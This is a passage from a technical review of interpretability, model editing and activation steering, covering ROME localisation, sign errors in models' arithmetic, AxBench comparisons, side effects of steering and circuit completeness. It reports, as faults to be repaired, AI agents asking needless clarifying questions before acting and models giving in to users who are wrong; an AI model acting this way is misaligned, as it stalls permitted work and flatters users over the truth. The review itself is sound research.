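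At layer 6, where ROME edits GPT-J by default, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, so edits worked slightly worse on facts with larger tracing effects there. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%, and the two together explained 94.8%.

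The 94.7% is less impressive than it looks, because it probably reflects the failure of edits at the last layer. ROME's average score was above 96% at every other layer, which left little variation there for tracing to explain. But those high scores count against the assumption, because edits worked at almost every layer, including layers far from where tracing found the fact. Hase and colleagues got the same result with other measures of success, such as performance on paraphrases.

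They then tried tasks closer to tracing, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In the closest task, they trained the model to give the right answer even with noise added to the subject, which has little practical use. Across four editing methods and five versions of the task, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation in editing success on average, and adding the tracing results never explained more than another 3.2 percentage points.

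Their explanation is that all layers add to the residual stream, so an edit at one layer can override what five or ten others have contributed. "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do," they write, though they find this puzzling because swapping a transformer's layers normally damages it badly. On this view, tracing shows where the model carries a fact, which may not be where an edit would be most effective. Tracing did help in choosing which token to edit, since ROME works better at the last token of the subject than at other tokens. The experiments covered short factual prompts and two models of at most 6 billion weights.

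A successful edit is also weak evidence that a behaviour is computed where the edit was made. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) develops a way to find the best possible edit at a given location. In the paper's example, the best edits at random locations changed the behaviour as effectively as retraining the whole model.

### A wrong sign in a determinant

Asked for the determinant of a 4×4 grid of numbers, Qwen 2.5 72B answered 323, while the right answer is 83. A determinant is a single number calculated from a square grid. The usual method multiplies each entry in the top row by the determinant of a smaller grid and combines the four products with alternating signs: plus, minus, plus, minus. Qwen wrote a minus in the third place, in front of −4 × 30, and so added 120 where it should have subtracted 120:

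345 − 160 + 120 + 18 = 323

345 − 160 − 120 + 18 = 83

*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar, November 2026) studies sign errors, wrong answers in which the first wrong value has the right size but the wrong sign. The researchers chose these errors because a single token decides the answer. They gave five open models thousands of determinants, and integrals that require integration by parts, a rule that introduces a new minus sign each time someone applies it. Two AI judges identified the sign errors, and a person decided the unclear cases. With correct solutions added for comparison, there were 3,253 cases, 1,528 of them with errors. The researchers used 1,000 cases to choose layers and held back the other 2,253 for testing.

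To find where a model settles on the sign, they replayed its own solution up to the token before the sign and applied the logit lens. This method converts the residual stream into logits at every layer, as if that layer were the last. At each layer they calculated

lead = logit of the sign the model wrote − logit of the other sign

In 70–100% of the errors with a clear final lead, depending on the model and the task, the lead peaked in the last quarter of the layers. In the 323 case, minus was 4.8 logits ahead before any layer had run, because Qwen's embedding for the closing bracket before the sign happens to give minus a higher logit. That lead disappeared in the middle layers, and minus took a lasting lead only in about the last 5% of the network.

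Agarwal and colleagues then calculated how much each feed-forward block added directly to the lead. In most models, a few late layers stood out. Layer 75 of Qwen's 80 added 1.74 logits to the lead when Qwen wrote minus in a faulty determinant, and subtracted 0.72 when it wrote plus. They call this layer a *stamp* because it pushes towards minus in both cases. Llama 3.3 70B's layer 79 added 1.13 logits when Llama wrote minus and 2.99 when it wrote plus. They call it an *amplifier* because it strengthens whichever sign is already ahead. Another of Qwen's stamps, at layer 78, was present before Qwen was trained as an assistant. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that it comes from ordinary mathematical writing, where negative numbers have a sign and positive ones usually don't, but they have not measured this.

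The same layers also write the correct signs, usually just as late, and four of the five models settled the signs of plain subtractions late too. The analysis therefore located where models write signs, which may not be where the errors begin. Agarwal and colleagues argue that an earlier mistake would have been visible in the middle layers. But the logit lens detects only information that already favours one output token over another. If Qwen made a mistake in tracking the alternating signs in a middle layer, that mistake could lie along a direction the lens doesn't detect. This reading fits one of their own experiments, in which they replaced a late layer's output during an error with its average from correct solutions. In the two models they tested, this corrected almost none of the errors.

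### Subtracting the sign direction

The main intervention uses a vector d, the difference between the output weights for "−" and those for "+", adjusted for the model's final rescaling step and set to length 1. At two late layers of each model, and only at the token before the sign, the researchers changed the output h of the feed-forward block to

h′ = h − α(h·d)d

With α = 1 this is ordinary ablation of a direction. With α = 3 it reverses the layer's contribution along d and doubles it, so an amount of 4 becomes 4 − 12 = −8. Because d is constructed to raise the score of minus and lower that of plus, a large enough subtraction so late in the network should turn almost any minus into a plus. The open questions are how large the subtraction must be and what else it changes.

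The table gives the results at α = 3 for solutions in which the model wrote a minus, with both batches of data combined.

| Model | Faulty determinants: minus flipped | Faulty integrals: minus flipped | Correct determinants: minus broken | Correct integrals: minus broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 42 of 121 | 21 of 26 | 131 of 138 | 24 of 24 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 62 of 185 | 69 of 91 | 92 of 147 | 86 of 114 |
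| Gemma 3 27B | 33 of 84 | 33 of 61 | 74 of 126 | 64 of 175 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 11 of 39 | 13 of 35 | 66 of 159 | 0 of 50 |
| Phi-4 14B | 6 of 173 | 4 of 108 | 2 of 176 | 0 of 130 |

The sign direction flipped 13 of 14 errors in the held-out half of Llama's integrals, the best result, and 8 of 12 in the other half. A random direction of the same size flipped 1 of 923, so the effect is specific to the sign direction.

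On Llama, however, the edit does more harm than good as a repair. In integrals, it corrected 21 wrong minus signs but also flipped every correct one. In determinants, counting plus signs too, it corrected 62 signs and made 140 correct ones wrong. The direction distinguishes minus from plus, but not a wrong minus from a right one. To use the edit as a repair, someone would first have to know which signs were wrong, and could then correct them directly.

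The test also falls far short of making a model better at mathematics. The researchers replayed a finished solution, changed the model at one token they already knew was wrong, and checked which sign had the higher score. They let the model continue from there in only a few cases, because at high doses it often never reached a readable final answer. Sign errors are also typical of weaker models. Gemini 3.1 Pro made none in the benchmark that the determinants come from.

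Agarwal and colleagues preregistered six predictions for each model, with pass marks, before scoring the held-out cases. Of the 29 predictions with a pass mark, 23 passed. Four of the six failures were for Gemma, where the layers chosen on the first batch were not the best ones. All six predictions for Phi-4 passed, but three of them were that the interventions would have little or no effect.

### Why the edit fails on Phi-4

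No model had a larger share of late peaks than Phi-4 (97% on determinants and 100% on integrals), yet the edit flipped only 10 of its 281 minus signs. Agarwal and colleagues give two reasons. The first is that Phi-4's wrong sign had a large lead over the right one, with a median of 17.8 logits in the first batch of determinants, or odds of about 54 million to one. For most of the other models, the median was between 5 and 8 logits. The second is that Phi-4 writes the sign redundantly, with about 15 feed-forward layers contributing to it. The two edited layers supplied only 19% of the feed-forward push towards the wrong sign on determinants and 26% on integrals.

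The size of the wrong sign's lead does not fully explain why the edit failed on Phi-4. Wrong signs led by an average of 14.6 logits on Llama's held-out integrals and 19.5 on Phi-4's held-out determinants. But the edit lowered Llama's lead by 20.7 logits and Phi-4's by only 9.0, presumably because the edited layers contribute much more to the choice of sign in Llama. Stronger edits did flip some of Phi-4's signs. At α = 12, editing a single layer flipped 12 of 57 determinant errors and 29 of 40 integral errors. When the researchers set the strength for each case from its own measured response, they flipped 5 of 10 determinant errors and 2 of 6 integral errors.

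But it is doubtful that they found the right layers in Phi-4. Ablating the five identified layers lowered the lead on held-out determinants by 0.19 logits, while ablating five random layers lowered it by 2.7 on average. They describe Phi-4's circuit as equally well localised, but they base this on the logit lens and each layer's direct contribution, which are both measured without intervening on the model. Phi-4 is therefore better evidence that observation can pick out the wrong layers than that knowing the right layers can fail to help change a behaviour.

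### Networks that compensate for removed parts

Redundancy of this kind has been a problem for ablation studies for some years. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes how, in factual recall, later components changed their output after researchers ablated one component, making up for part of the loss. Earlier work on GPT-2 small had found "backup heads", attention heads that take over when others are missing. The effect is surprising because a model never loses a component in normal use, so the spare capacity seems wasteful.

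*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured self-repair in Pythia 1B on a million tokens of ordinary text, and also found it in models of other sizes and families. The paper compared how much a head adds directly to a logit with how much the logit falls when the head is removed. If a head adds 2 to the logit but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.5, later layers have made up the other 1.5. The repair is usually incomplete, so removing a head still has a small effect.

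Agarwal and colleagues see the same thing in their models, since removing one layer often did little while removing five together did much more. But the layers' separate effects can simply add up to this result. In Qwen, removing the most important single layer lowered the lead on determinants by 0.46 logits. Five layers with that effect would lower it by 2.3, close to the 2.5 measured when five were removed together. That suggests each layer contributes part of the effect, and compensation between layers isn't needed to explain the result. Phi-4 looks more like real self-repair, because removing all 15 contributing layers lowered the lead by only 1.3 logits. Even there, the small drop may be partly due to the method, which replaced each layer's output with an average. An average over similar solutions would still contain much of any constant push towards minus.

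Sharing and self-repair both make single ablations misleading. If an engineer removes one component and the behaviour doesn't change, that component may still have been computing it.

### Whether knowing the mechanism helps

Agarwal and colleagues argue that the place does not predict whether an edit will work but the mechanism does, because subtraction works better on stamps than on amplifiers. Their data do not support this distinction between stamps and amplifiers. Llama, the clearest amplifier, had the highest flip rate on integrals, and Mistral, whose layers fit neither type clearly, was close behind. How much of the push passes through the edited layers, compared with the size of the lead, explains the results better, but the researchers had to intervene to find out how much did.

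*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) provides better evidence that localisation can guide a change. It studied vectors that make a model perform a simple task, such as putting a word into the past tense. The layers where activation patching restored the task overlapped substantially with the layers where steering worked best. When no working vector could be extracted, as with spelling a word backwards, patching mostly found no effective layer either. In this study, both the localisation method and the steering it was meant to predict intervened on activations, whereas Hase and colleagues compared an intervention on activations with a change to weights.

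The strongest evidence that locating a behaviour can make it possible to change it comes from *Human Interventions as Labels* (Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe, 2026), a study of AI agents that ask needless questions. For example, a user says "ship the draft addressed to Sam", and the agent asks which draft the user means even though there is only one. In each of five models, the researchers found a direction at one layer that controlled whether the agent asked or acted. Moving the activation along this direction turned 72–100% of the needless questions into correct actions, while random directions changed at most 1 case in 74. One of the five models was Phi-4, so although it resisted the sign edit, it does not resist all edits to its internals.

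Their analysis also gave a reason not to focus on improving the model's ability to recognise clear requests. In four of the five models, a probe could already read from the activations that the request was clear, and changing this information had no effect on whether the model asked a question. Zavattari and colleagues therefore used the information as a trigger, and steered only when one probe indicated a clear request and another indicated that the model was about to ask. This cut the workload of a simulated supervisor by more than half and preserved the useful questions, while an instruction in the prompt increased the workload. The sign edit broke correct answers because it lacked such a trigger.

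The advantage mostly disappeared when the researchers tried to make the change permanent. They fine-tuned each model on the supervisor's corrections twice, once changing only the layers they had identified and once without that restriction. On Qwen 2.5 3B, the restricted version met all the criteria, while the unrestricted one damaged behaviour that should have stayed the same. The unrestricted version did better on three other models, and on Phi-4 the result varied between runs. The researchers had written down a geometric rule to predict which models would suit the restricted version. It failed, as did a revised rule, and they stopped there. Other researchers have also used knowledge of a model's internals to guide training. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) uses knowledge of the mechanism to edit and remove facts more robustly, and *Constructive Circuit Amplification* (2025) trains only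 the components that promote the right token in a mathematical solution, for up to 50 steps.

Even closely related tasks can differ in how concentrated their computation is. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compares two tasks based on small algebraic systems. In one, cutting a single attention connection removed 94% of the effect of an edit. In the other, no single component accounted for more than 24%, and a route of four connections accounted for about 69%. In both tasks, the information lay along only one or two directions, so a compact representation did not guarantee that a single component updated it.

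Trying a weak version of an edit first may show, with little compute, whether the full edit will work. In *Predictive Memory Localization*, Jing, Tian and colleagues (2026) used 3,000 questions and a small Qwen model to try to predict whether steering at strengths of 0.25 and 0.5 would change an answer without damaging related knowledge or other abilities. Measurements of where and how clearly the model represented the answer added little to the prediction. The response to steering at a strength of 0.1 was the best predictor, and in a follow-up on three models it reached an average AUROC of 0.80 to 0.83. Most edits still failed. In the main experiment, the best directions changed the answer cleanly at some strength in 12.3% of cases, compared with 8.9% for random directions.

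## How well steering works and what else it changes

Jing and colleagues required steering to change an answer without causing other damage. This requirement combines several measures that are worth separating. *Efficacy* is how far an intervention moves the target behaviour on average. *Reliability* is the share of inputs on which it moves the behaviour in the intended direction. *Selectivity* is how little else it changes.

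The triage experiments, for example, measured efficacy but not selectivity. Most studies also report averages, which can hide poor reliability. If steering raises the average probability of a truthful answer by 12.5 points, the probability may have risen by 12.5 points on every question, or from 0 to 100% on one question in eight and not at all on the rest.

### AxBench: steering against prompting and fine-tuning

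*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering with prompting and fine-tuning on Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Each test used 500 concepts taken from the labels of published sparse autoencoder features. For each concept, methods that needed training data could use 72 example responses with the concept and 72 without it.

Each method then had to make the model work the concept into its answers to ordinary instructions. GPT-4o mini rated every answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept (C), relevance to the instruction (I) and fluency (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

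score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

Ratings of 2, 1 and 2 give 3/(0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.5. If any rating is 0, the score is 0, so a method gets no credit for a good answer that leaves out the concept or for gibberish that mentions it. For methods with an adjustable strength, Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths on half the instructions and scored the best one on the other half. They also tested how well most methods detect a concept in a text.

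| Method | What it changes | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | An instruction in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | Activations, in several trained directions | not tested | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (2B only) | All weights | not tested | 0.676 |
| LoRA | Small trained additions to the weights | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Activations, along one trained direction | 0.938 | 0.543 |
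| Difference of averages | Activations, along one computed direction | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature | Activations, along a dictionary vector | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | Activations, along the probe's weights | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting steered best, and the methods closest to interpretability research did badly. The linear probe was among the best detectors but among the worst at steering, which fits the earlier point that the best vector for detecting a concept may not be the best for adding it. Similarly, when Wu and colleagues chose the SAE feature that best detected each concept instead of the one with the matching label, detection rose to 0.917 but the steering score fell to 0.157.

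### Whether the ranking has changed since

The SAE scores were low partly because of the labels. Wu and colleagues noted that the automatic labels tend to describe single words and miss broader ideas. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) relabelled features of Gemma 2 9B by matching them to the tags that users put on Stack Exchange posts. They kept up to 50 well-matched features per forum and chose a steering strength for each. On several forums these features scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though prompting still scored higher. Some features therefore steer well, but a developer who wants to correct a particular fault may not find a feature for it.

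Other methods have overtaken prompting on AxBench's own score. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, looked at what a prompt does to activations, by running the same response with and without the instruction that had produced it. The instruction changed activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, whereas ordinary steering pushes equally at every token. Their method, PSR, imitates the prompt with a trained vector v and a trained gate g:

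h′ = h + α·g(h)·v, where g(h) = max(0, w·h + c)

Applied at every layer, PSR scored 0.871 on the 2B model and 1.120 on the 9B model, compared with 0.731 and 1.075 for prompting. In *Beyond Steering Vector*, Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained a network called FLAS that reads a description of the concept and moves the activation in three steps, recalculating the change each time. On concepts absent from its training, FLAS scored 1.015 and 1.113, compared with 0.762 and 1.091 for prompting. Steering now leads clearly on the small model and narrowly on the larger one. But FLAS has 98 million trained weights for the 2B model, and its gains come more from that training than from any diagnosis of the model it steers.

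AxBench's score covers only two kinds of side effect, relevance and fluency. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared 23 methods on eleven, including knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to harmful requests. They divided each loss by the range of its scale and averaged the eleven results. On the 9B model, PSR raised the concept rating by 1.30 points, and the eleven measures fell by an average of 12% of their range. No activation steering method expressed concepts more strongly than prompting without larger side effects. Part of their results for the 2B model, all on 0–2 scales, shows the pattern:

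| Method | Concept gain | Relevance loss | Fluency loss | Relevance loss, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.47 |
| PSR, all layers | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.58 |
| FLAS | 1.06 | 0.67 | 0.15 | 0.57 |
| Difference of averages | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.61 |

The last column covers prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. For 11 of the 13 methods compared across languages, steering reduced relevance more in these languages than in English, so a developer who tests only in English may underestimate the harm.

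Yang and colleagues reasonably conclude that steering does not yet surpass prompting, but choosing between PSR and prompting involves a trade-off, since PSR has a stronger effect and does more damage. The comparison may also understate how well FLAS can perform. Yang and colleagues report training nearly every method on 500 concepts, while Jin and colleagues used 16,000 and found that FLAS needed between 1,900 and 5,500 to beat prompting on new concepts. Still, a third analysis points the same way as Yang and colleagues' conclusion. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) set a minimum rating for fluency and relevance on AxBench. Once the minimum passed 1.2 out of 2, scores dropped sharply, and the methods with the strongest effects lost the most.

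It is less clear how far these results apply to repair. AxBench tests how well methods make a model insert a topic into its responses. Prompting has an advantage at this because developers train models to follow instructions, but faults that need repair often persist despite instructions. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) also criticises AxBench's concepts as often too fine-grained and not organised by domain.

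The best argument for steering may be that it can be added to a prompt. Heyman and Vandeputte tested whether four models obeyed formatting instructions. With the prompt alone, the models complied 62–86% of the time. Adding a single-layer version of PSR raised this to 83–93% but lowered the text's coherence by 0.2–6 points out of 100.

### Why directions interfere

Suppose a model's later layers read some other behaviour from the activation with a vector b. Steering along v changes that reading from b·h to

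b·(h + αv) = b·h + α(b·v)

The side effect on another reading is the steering strength times the dot product of the two vectors. For vectors of length 1, the dot product is the cosine of the angle between them. At 90 degrees the other reading doesn't change, and at 60 degrees it changes by half the steering strength. Two random directions in a space of 3,584 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02 (one over the square root of 3,584), so a random push barely affects any particular behaviour. Directions for real behaviours overlap much more, partly because related behaviours share content and partly because of superposition.

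If a model used the same vector to read and write each behaviour, interference between two behaviours would be symmetric, because a·b = b·a. With separate vectors, it can be asymmetric. For example, behaviour A might have the writing vector (1, 0) and the reading vector (1, −0.5), while behaviour B has the writing vector (0, 1) and the reading vector (0.5, 1). Steering A by one unit then raises the reading of B by 0.5, since (1, 0)·(0.5, 1) = 0.5, but steering B by one unit lowers the reading of A by 0.5, since (0, 1)·(1, −0.5) = −0.5.

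### Side effects across 67 behaviours

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, found many pairs like this in real models. They listed 67 behaviours, from explaining code to refusing harmful requests, and built a steering vector for each in Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. In each model, 15 to 20 behaviours failed their test of whether steering reliably changed the intended behaviour. With the rest they built a *cross-effect matrix*, in which each row is a steered behaviour and each column a measured one.

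To fill in a row, they steered the model at five strengths on 96 prompts and sampled four replies each time. They kept the strengths within a range where the text stayed fluent. A larger model then scored every reply on all 67 behaviours, mostly from 1 to 4. For each prompt, they fitted a line through the scores for one behaviour. If the strengths are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 and the average scores are 2.0, 2.1, 2.3, 2.4 and 2.7, the slope is

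(−2×2.0 − 1×2.1 + 0×2.3 + 1×2.4 + 2×2.7) / (4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4) = 0.17

The matrix entry is the average slope over all prompts. Multiplying it by the width of the range, here 4, gives a total change of 0.68 points.

Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a statistically significant side effect, or 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. Their median size was 0.20 to 0.25 points, while random directions changed scores by about 0.007. Many of these effects reflect a single trade-off between elaborate and terse replies, which accounts for about 64% of the variance in the matrix. For example, steering for initiative also brings more examples and longer explanations. About half of the significant effects stayed largely the same after Ong and colleagues removed this pattern.

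In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose its uncertainty more often, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours where steering towards each significantly affected the other, 18–26% had effects with opposite signs. No measure of similarity between two steering vectors can predict both effects in such a pair, because its value is the same in both directions. Cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects.

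### Forecasting side effects before steering

Ong and colleagues' own forecast treats reading and writing separately. From ordinary, unsteered replies they trained a probe r for each behaviour, and a matrix W that predicts the activation a few layers further on from the activation at the steering layer. The forecast for steering along v is then

predicted effect = (Wv)·r

Researchers tested a method for predicting steering's side effects, using behaviours whose side effects they had withheld from it. Among the tenth of effects it predicted to be largest, it got the sign right 68%, 78% and 71% of the time for the three models. Always guessing the more common sign would have been right 50–58% of the time.

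These predictions are less useful than they sound. Plain cosine similarity got 66%, 75% and 67% of signs right in its own top tenth, and the difference was not statistically significant, although cosine similarity works only for behaviours that have a working steering vector. More seriously, the flagged tenth contained only 18–23% of the largest effects, compared with the 10% that random flagging would have found. Flagging half of all effects found 62–69%. Knowing which behaviours are generally sensitive to steering was a better guide to size, but that requires steering the model many times first. An AI judge also produced the scores, and a human rater's rankings agreed well with the judge's on only 4 of 15 behaviours.

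### Choosing a strength within a capability budget

Another way to limit side effects is to decide in advance how much damage is acceptable. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) did this for seven behaviours, including sycophancy (agreeing with users whether or not they are right), refusal and hallucination, in four models with 7 to 8 billion weights. Raj built the steering vectors from pairs of opposite answers, chose a layer for each behaviour, and tried strengths from −2 to 2. Raj measured the gain as the change in probability of the desired answer on two-choice questions, and the damage as the change in accuracy on three *protected* tests of knowledge, science and common sense.

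The rule picks the strength with the largest gain whose damage stays within a budget. To be cautious, Raj takes the lower end of the confidence interval for each accuracy change and uses the worst of the three tests. With invented numbers, in percentage points, the choice might look like this:

| Strength | Behavioural gain | Worst lower bound on accuracy change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 4 | −0.8 |
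| 1 | 9 | −2.4 |
| 1.5 | 13 | −4.6 |
| 2 | 12 | −9.0 |

With a budget of 1 point, the only allowed strengths are 0 and 0.5, so the rule gives 0.5. It gives strength 1 for a budget of 3 points and strength 1.5 for a budget of 5. Strength 2 would be a bad choice at any budget, because it gains less than strength 1.5 and does more damage. Raj calls the plot of the best gain for each budget a *behaviour–capability frontier*.

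Raj then kept each choice fixed and repeated both kinds of test on new questions. Each budget had 56 cases (four models, seven behaviours, and two directions, towards more or less of the behaviour).

| Budget | Rule chose some steering | Of these, passed both new tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

The chosen interventions gained an average of 12.5 points on the questions used to select them and 12.4 on new ones, while random directions of the same size gained almost nothing. The failures at the 1-point limit came mostly from the accuracy tests, and some may be due to sample size rather than damage. If steering makes a model lose 60 correct answers on a 1,500-question test and gain 60 others, its accuracy is unchanged, but the lower confidence bound on the change is still more than 1 point below zero.

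The budget limits losses only on the tests it covers. With the 3-point settings, accuracy fell by an average of 10.2 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems outside the budget. Raj used only 64 of these problems, so the loss was statistically clear in 14 of the 56 cases, but an average loss that large is hard to dismiss.

Steering that worked on two-choice questions did not always work on free text either. A blinded AI judge scored the models' written replies from 0 to 4 for each behaviour. For sycophancy, steering worked in both directions. The average score was 1.35 when Raj steered against it, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 with steering towards it. For hallucination, the average was 1.86 without steering and about 2.08 with steering in *either* direction, so steering against it, if anything, made it slightly worse. These figures leave out 12 of 288 comparisons in which at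 least one reply never ended.

Raj cites earlier work by Tan and colleagues (2024) and others reporting that steering effects vary substantially from prompt to prompt. The gains Raj reports are averages, so they don't show how many individual answers shifted in the intended direction.

### Side effects of editing weights

Editing a fact in a model's weights causes interference by the same arithmetic. A ROME edit that moves the Space Needle (input k) to Paris also changes the block's output for any other subject (input k₂) by

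(v − Wk) · (uᵀk₂)/(uᵀk)

If uᵀk₂ is a tenth of uᵀk, the other subject receives a tenth of the change intended for the Space Needle. The effect was small in Meng and colleagues' tests, but they tested each edit separately. A developer who corrects a thousand facts adds a thousand such terms to the weights, and every input passes through all of them.

Broader changes to the weights have side effects too. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, full fine-tuning of the 2B model lowered relevance by 0.68 points on the 13 concepts they tested, a larger drop than with PSR or LoRA. So the side effects of steering are not a reason to expect fewer side effects from a permanent change.

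### Whether forecasts and limits make side effects manageable

Ong and colleagues hope developers will use forecasts to decide which behaviours to check before deploying a steering vector. Developers can then use a budget like Raj's to limit the vector's strength. This approach is much better than picking a strength because a few replies look right, and the evidence supports part of it. Side effects are repeatable, so measuring them once is informative, and the behavioural gains at the strengths Raj chose persisted on new questions.

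The forecast is of little use to a developer with only one vector to test. Training it took 1,288 to 2,039 unsteered replies per model. Measuring one row of the matrix directly takes about as many steered replies (96 × 5 × 4 = 1,920) and shows the actual side effects, whereas the forecast misses most of the large ones. Forecasting saves work only when someone wants to screen dozens of candidate vectors.

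Neither method helps with behaviours that nobody thought to list. Raj's protected tests did not reveal the loss in mathematics, and a longer list would still have gaps, since users ask general-purpose models for far more than any list contains. Steering less often, as Zavattari and colleagues did with their two probes, may therefore be safer than steering more gently, because the model runs unchanged whenever steering is not triggered. This works only if the trigger is accurate, and Xun's detector was inaccurate.

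## What explanations of a model's computation leave out

An engineer needs an explanation of the fault to choose what to steer, ablate or edit, but an explanation can be right about everything it mentions and still omit something that matters. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) proposed three criteria for judging a circuit. A circuit is *faithful* if it performs the task about as well as the whole model, *complete* if it contains every component the model uses for the task, and *minimal* if it contains no others. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) lists the same three as the field's usual tests. Faithfulness in this sense is a weak test because it compares only performance, so a circuit can pass while describing only part of what produced the output.

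### Measuring completeness

Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. They measured performance by

F = average of (logit of the right name − logit of the wrong name)

The whole model M scores 3.56 and ranks the right name above the repeated one 99.3% of the time. Working backwards from the logits, the researchers found a circuit C of 26 attention heads, out of 144. Some of these heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others reduce attention to the repeated name, and a third group copies the remaining name to the output. To score the circuit alone, the researchers replaced the output of everything else they were testing with its average over similar sentences that contain three unrelated names.

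If C∖K means "C without the components in K", the three criteria become

faithfulness gap = |F(M) − F(C)|

incompleteness for K = |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|

minimality score of component v = |F(C∖(K∪{v})) − F(C∖K)|

A circuit is complete if its incompleteness is small for every set K of its components, meaning that the circuit and the model behave similarly when K is disabled in both. It is minimal if every component v has a large minimality score for at least one choice of K.

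A toy example shows why completeness needs the extra set K. Suppose a model gives in to users who are wrong, and does so through two separate routes. Route A responds to the user's credentials and route B to the user's insistence. In all the test prompts the user is a professor who insists, so either route alone is enough to make the model give in. Let F be 4 when the model gives in and 0 when it doesn't.

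| Removed | Whole model | Explanation {A} | Explanation {A, B} |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| A | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| B | 4 | – | 4 |
| A and B | 0 | – | 0 |

The explanation {A} is perfectly faithful because it and the model both score 4. When A is removed, the explanation predicts a score of 0, but the model still gives in through B and scores 4, so the incompleteness is 4. An engineer who trusted this explanation would ablate A and find the fault unchanged.

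Minimality needs K for the same reason. Removing A from {A, B} has no effect while B remains, so A looks superfluous. If B is removed first (K = {B}), removing A lowers the score from 4 to 0. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) treats such arrangements as logic gates and distinguishes OR gates, like this one, from AND and ADDER gates.

### How complete the indirect-object circuit is

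The circuit in GPT-2 small had a faithfulness gap of 0.46, which means it reproduced 87% of the model's performance. But when Wang and colleagues removed all the heads that normally copy the name, performance fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over (the self-repair described earlier). They added eight backup heads to the circuit. They also scored a smaller circuit that left out the backup heads and some heads that push against the right answer. Its faithfulness gap was only about 0.1, so it scored better despite being less complete. Only removing further heads revealed what was missing.

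The fuller circuit did well in tests that removed random sets of heads or whole groups of them, but these tests could not cover all 67 million subsets of its 26 heads. A search for the worst case, which built up the removed set K one head at a time, found sets with an incompleteness of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the model's score. The experiments also left all the feed-forward blocks in place. Removing every feed-forward block after the first makes the model unable to do the task, so these blocks contribute something that the circuit doesn't describe.

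It is unclear how much the worst cases matter in practice, because they mostly mix heads from several groups and nobody would choose them as a repair. An engineer can check just the one set K that a planned repair would remove, which takes two measurements instead of 67 million. Even though the circuit is incomplete, it led to a correct prediction. Because the circuit relies on detecting repeated names, Wang and colleagues expected that a second mention of "Mary" would confuse the model. The model preferred the wrong name in 23% of these cases, compared with 0.7% normally and 0.4% when the extra sentence mentioned "John".

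### What sparse autoencoders miss

Researchers who build a circuit from attention heads start with a full list of heads, but a list of sparse autoencoder features is incomplete. Whatever the features don't cover ends up in the error term ε.

The training objective creates some of this error on purpose, as in the two-dimensional example earlier. Suppose a concept has strength z along a dictionary vector of length 1 that is perpendicular to the other active ones. If the autoencoder gives the feature a strength of f, the concept adds

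(z − f)² + λf

to the loss. This is smallest at f = z − λ/2, or at f = 0 if z is below λ/2. With λ = 0.5, a concept of strength 2 gets a feature strength of 1.75 and leaves 0.25 in the error. A concept of strength 0.2 goes into the error entirely. Newer autoencoders use other penalties that reduce this shrinkage, but they still accept some error in exchange for using few features.

The error also contains concepts for which the dictionary has no vector. Training minimises the average loss, which is hardly affected by a concept that occurs in one token in a million, so a vector usually lowers the loss more if it represents something common. Rare faults are therefore among the concepts most likely to be missing. The choice of training text also affects which concepts are missing. In an Alignment Forum post, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025), of Google DeepMind's interpretability team,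 suspected that their published dictionaries for a chat model lacked concepts specific to chat because they had trained the dictionaries on pretraining text. After they trained the dictionaries further on the model's own conversations, single features became better at detecting harmful requests.

Anthropic's researchers trained a dictionary of 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku, of the kind used for attribution graphs, and it left a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%. Even a small error can have large effects, because errors at one layer grow in later layers. In an 18-layer research model, their largest dictionary left an error of 11.5%, but when they replaced the model's feed-forward blocks with features, it chose the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts, which excluded the easiest ones.

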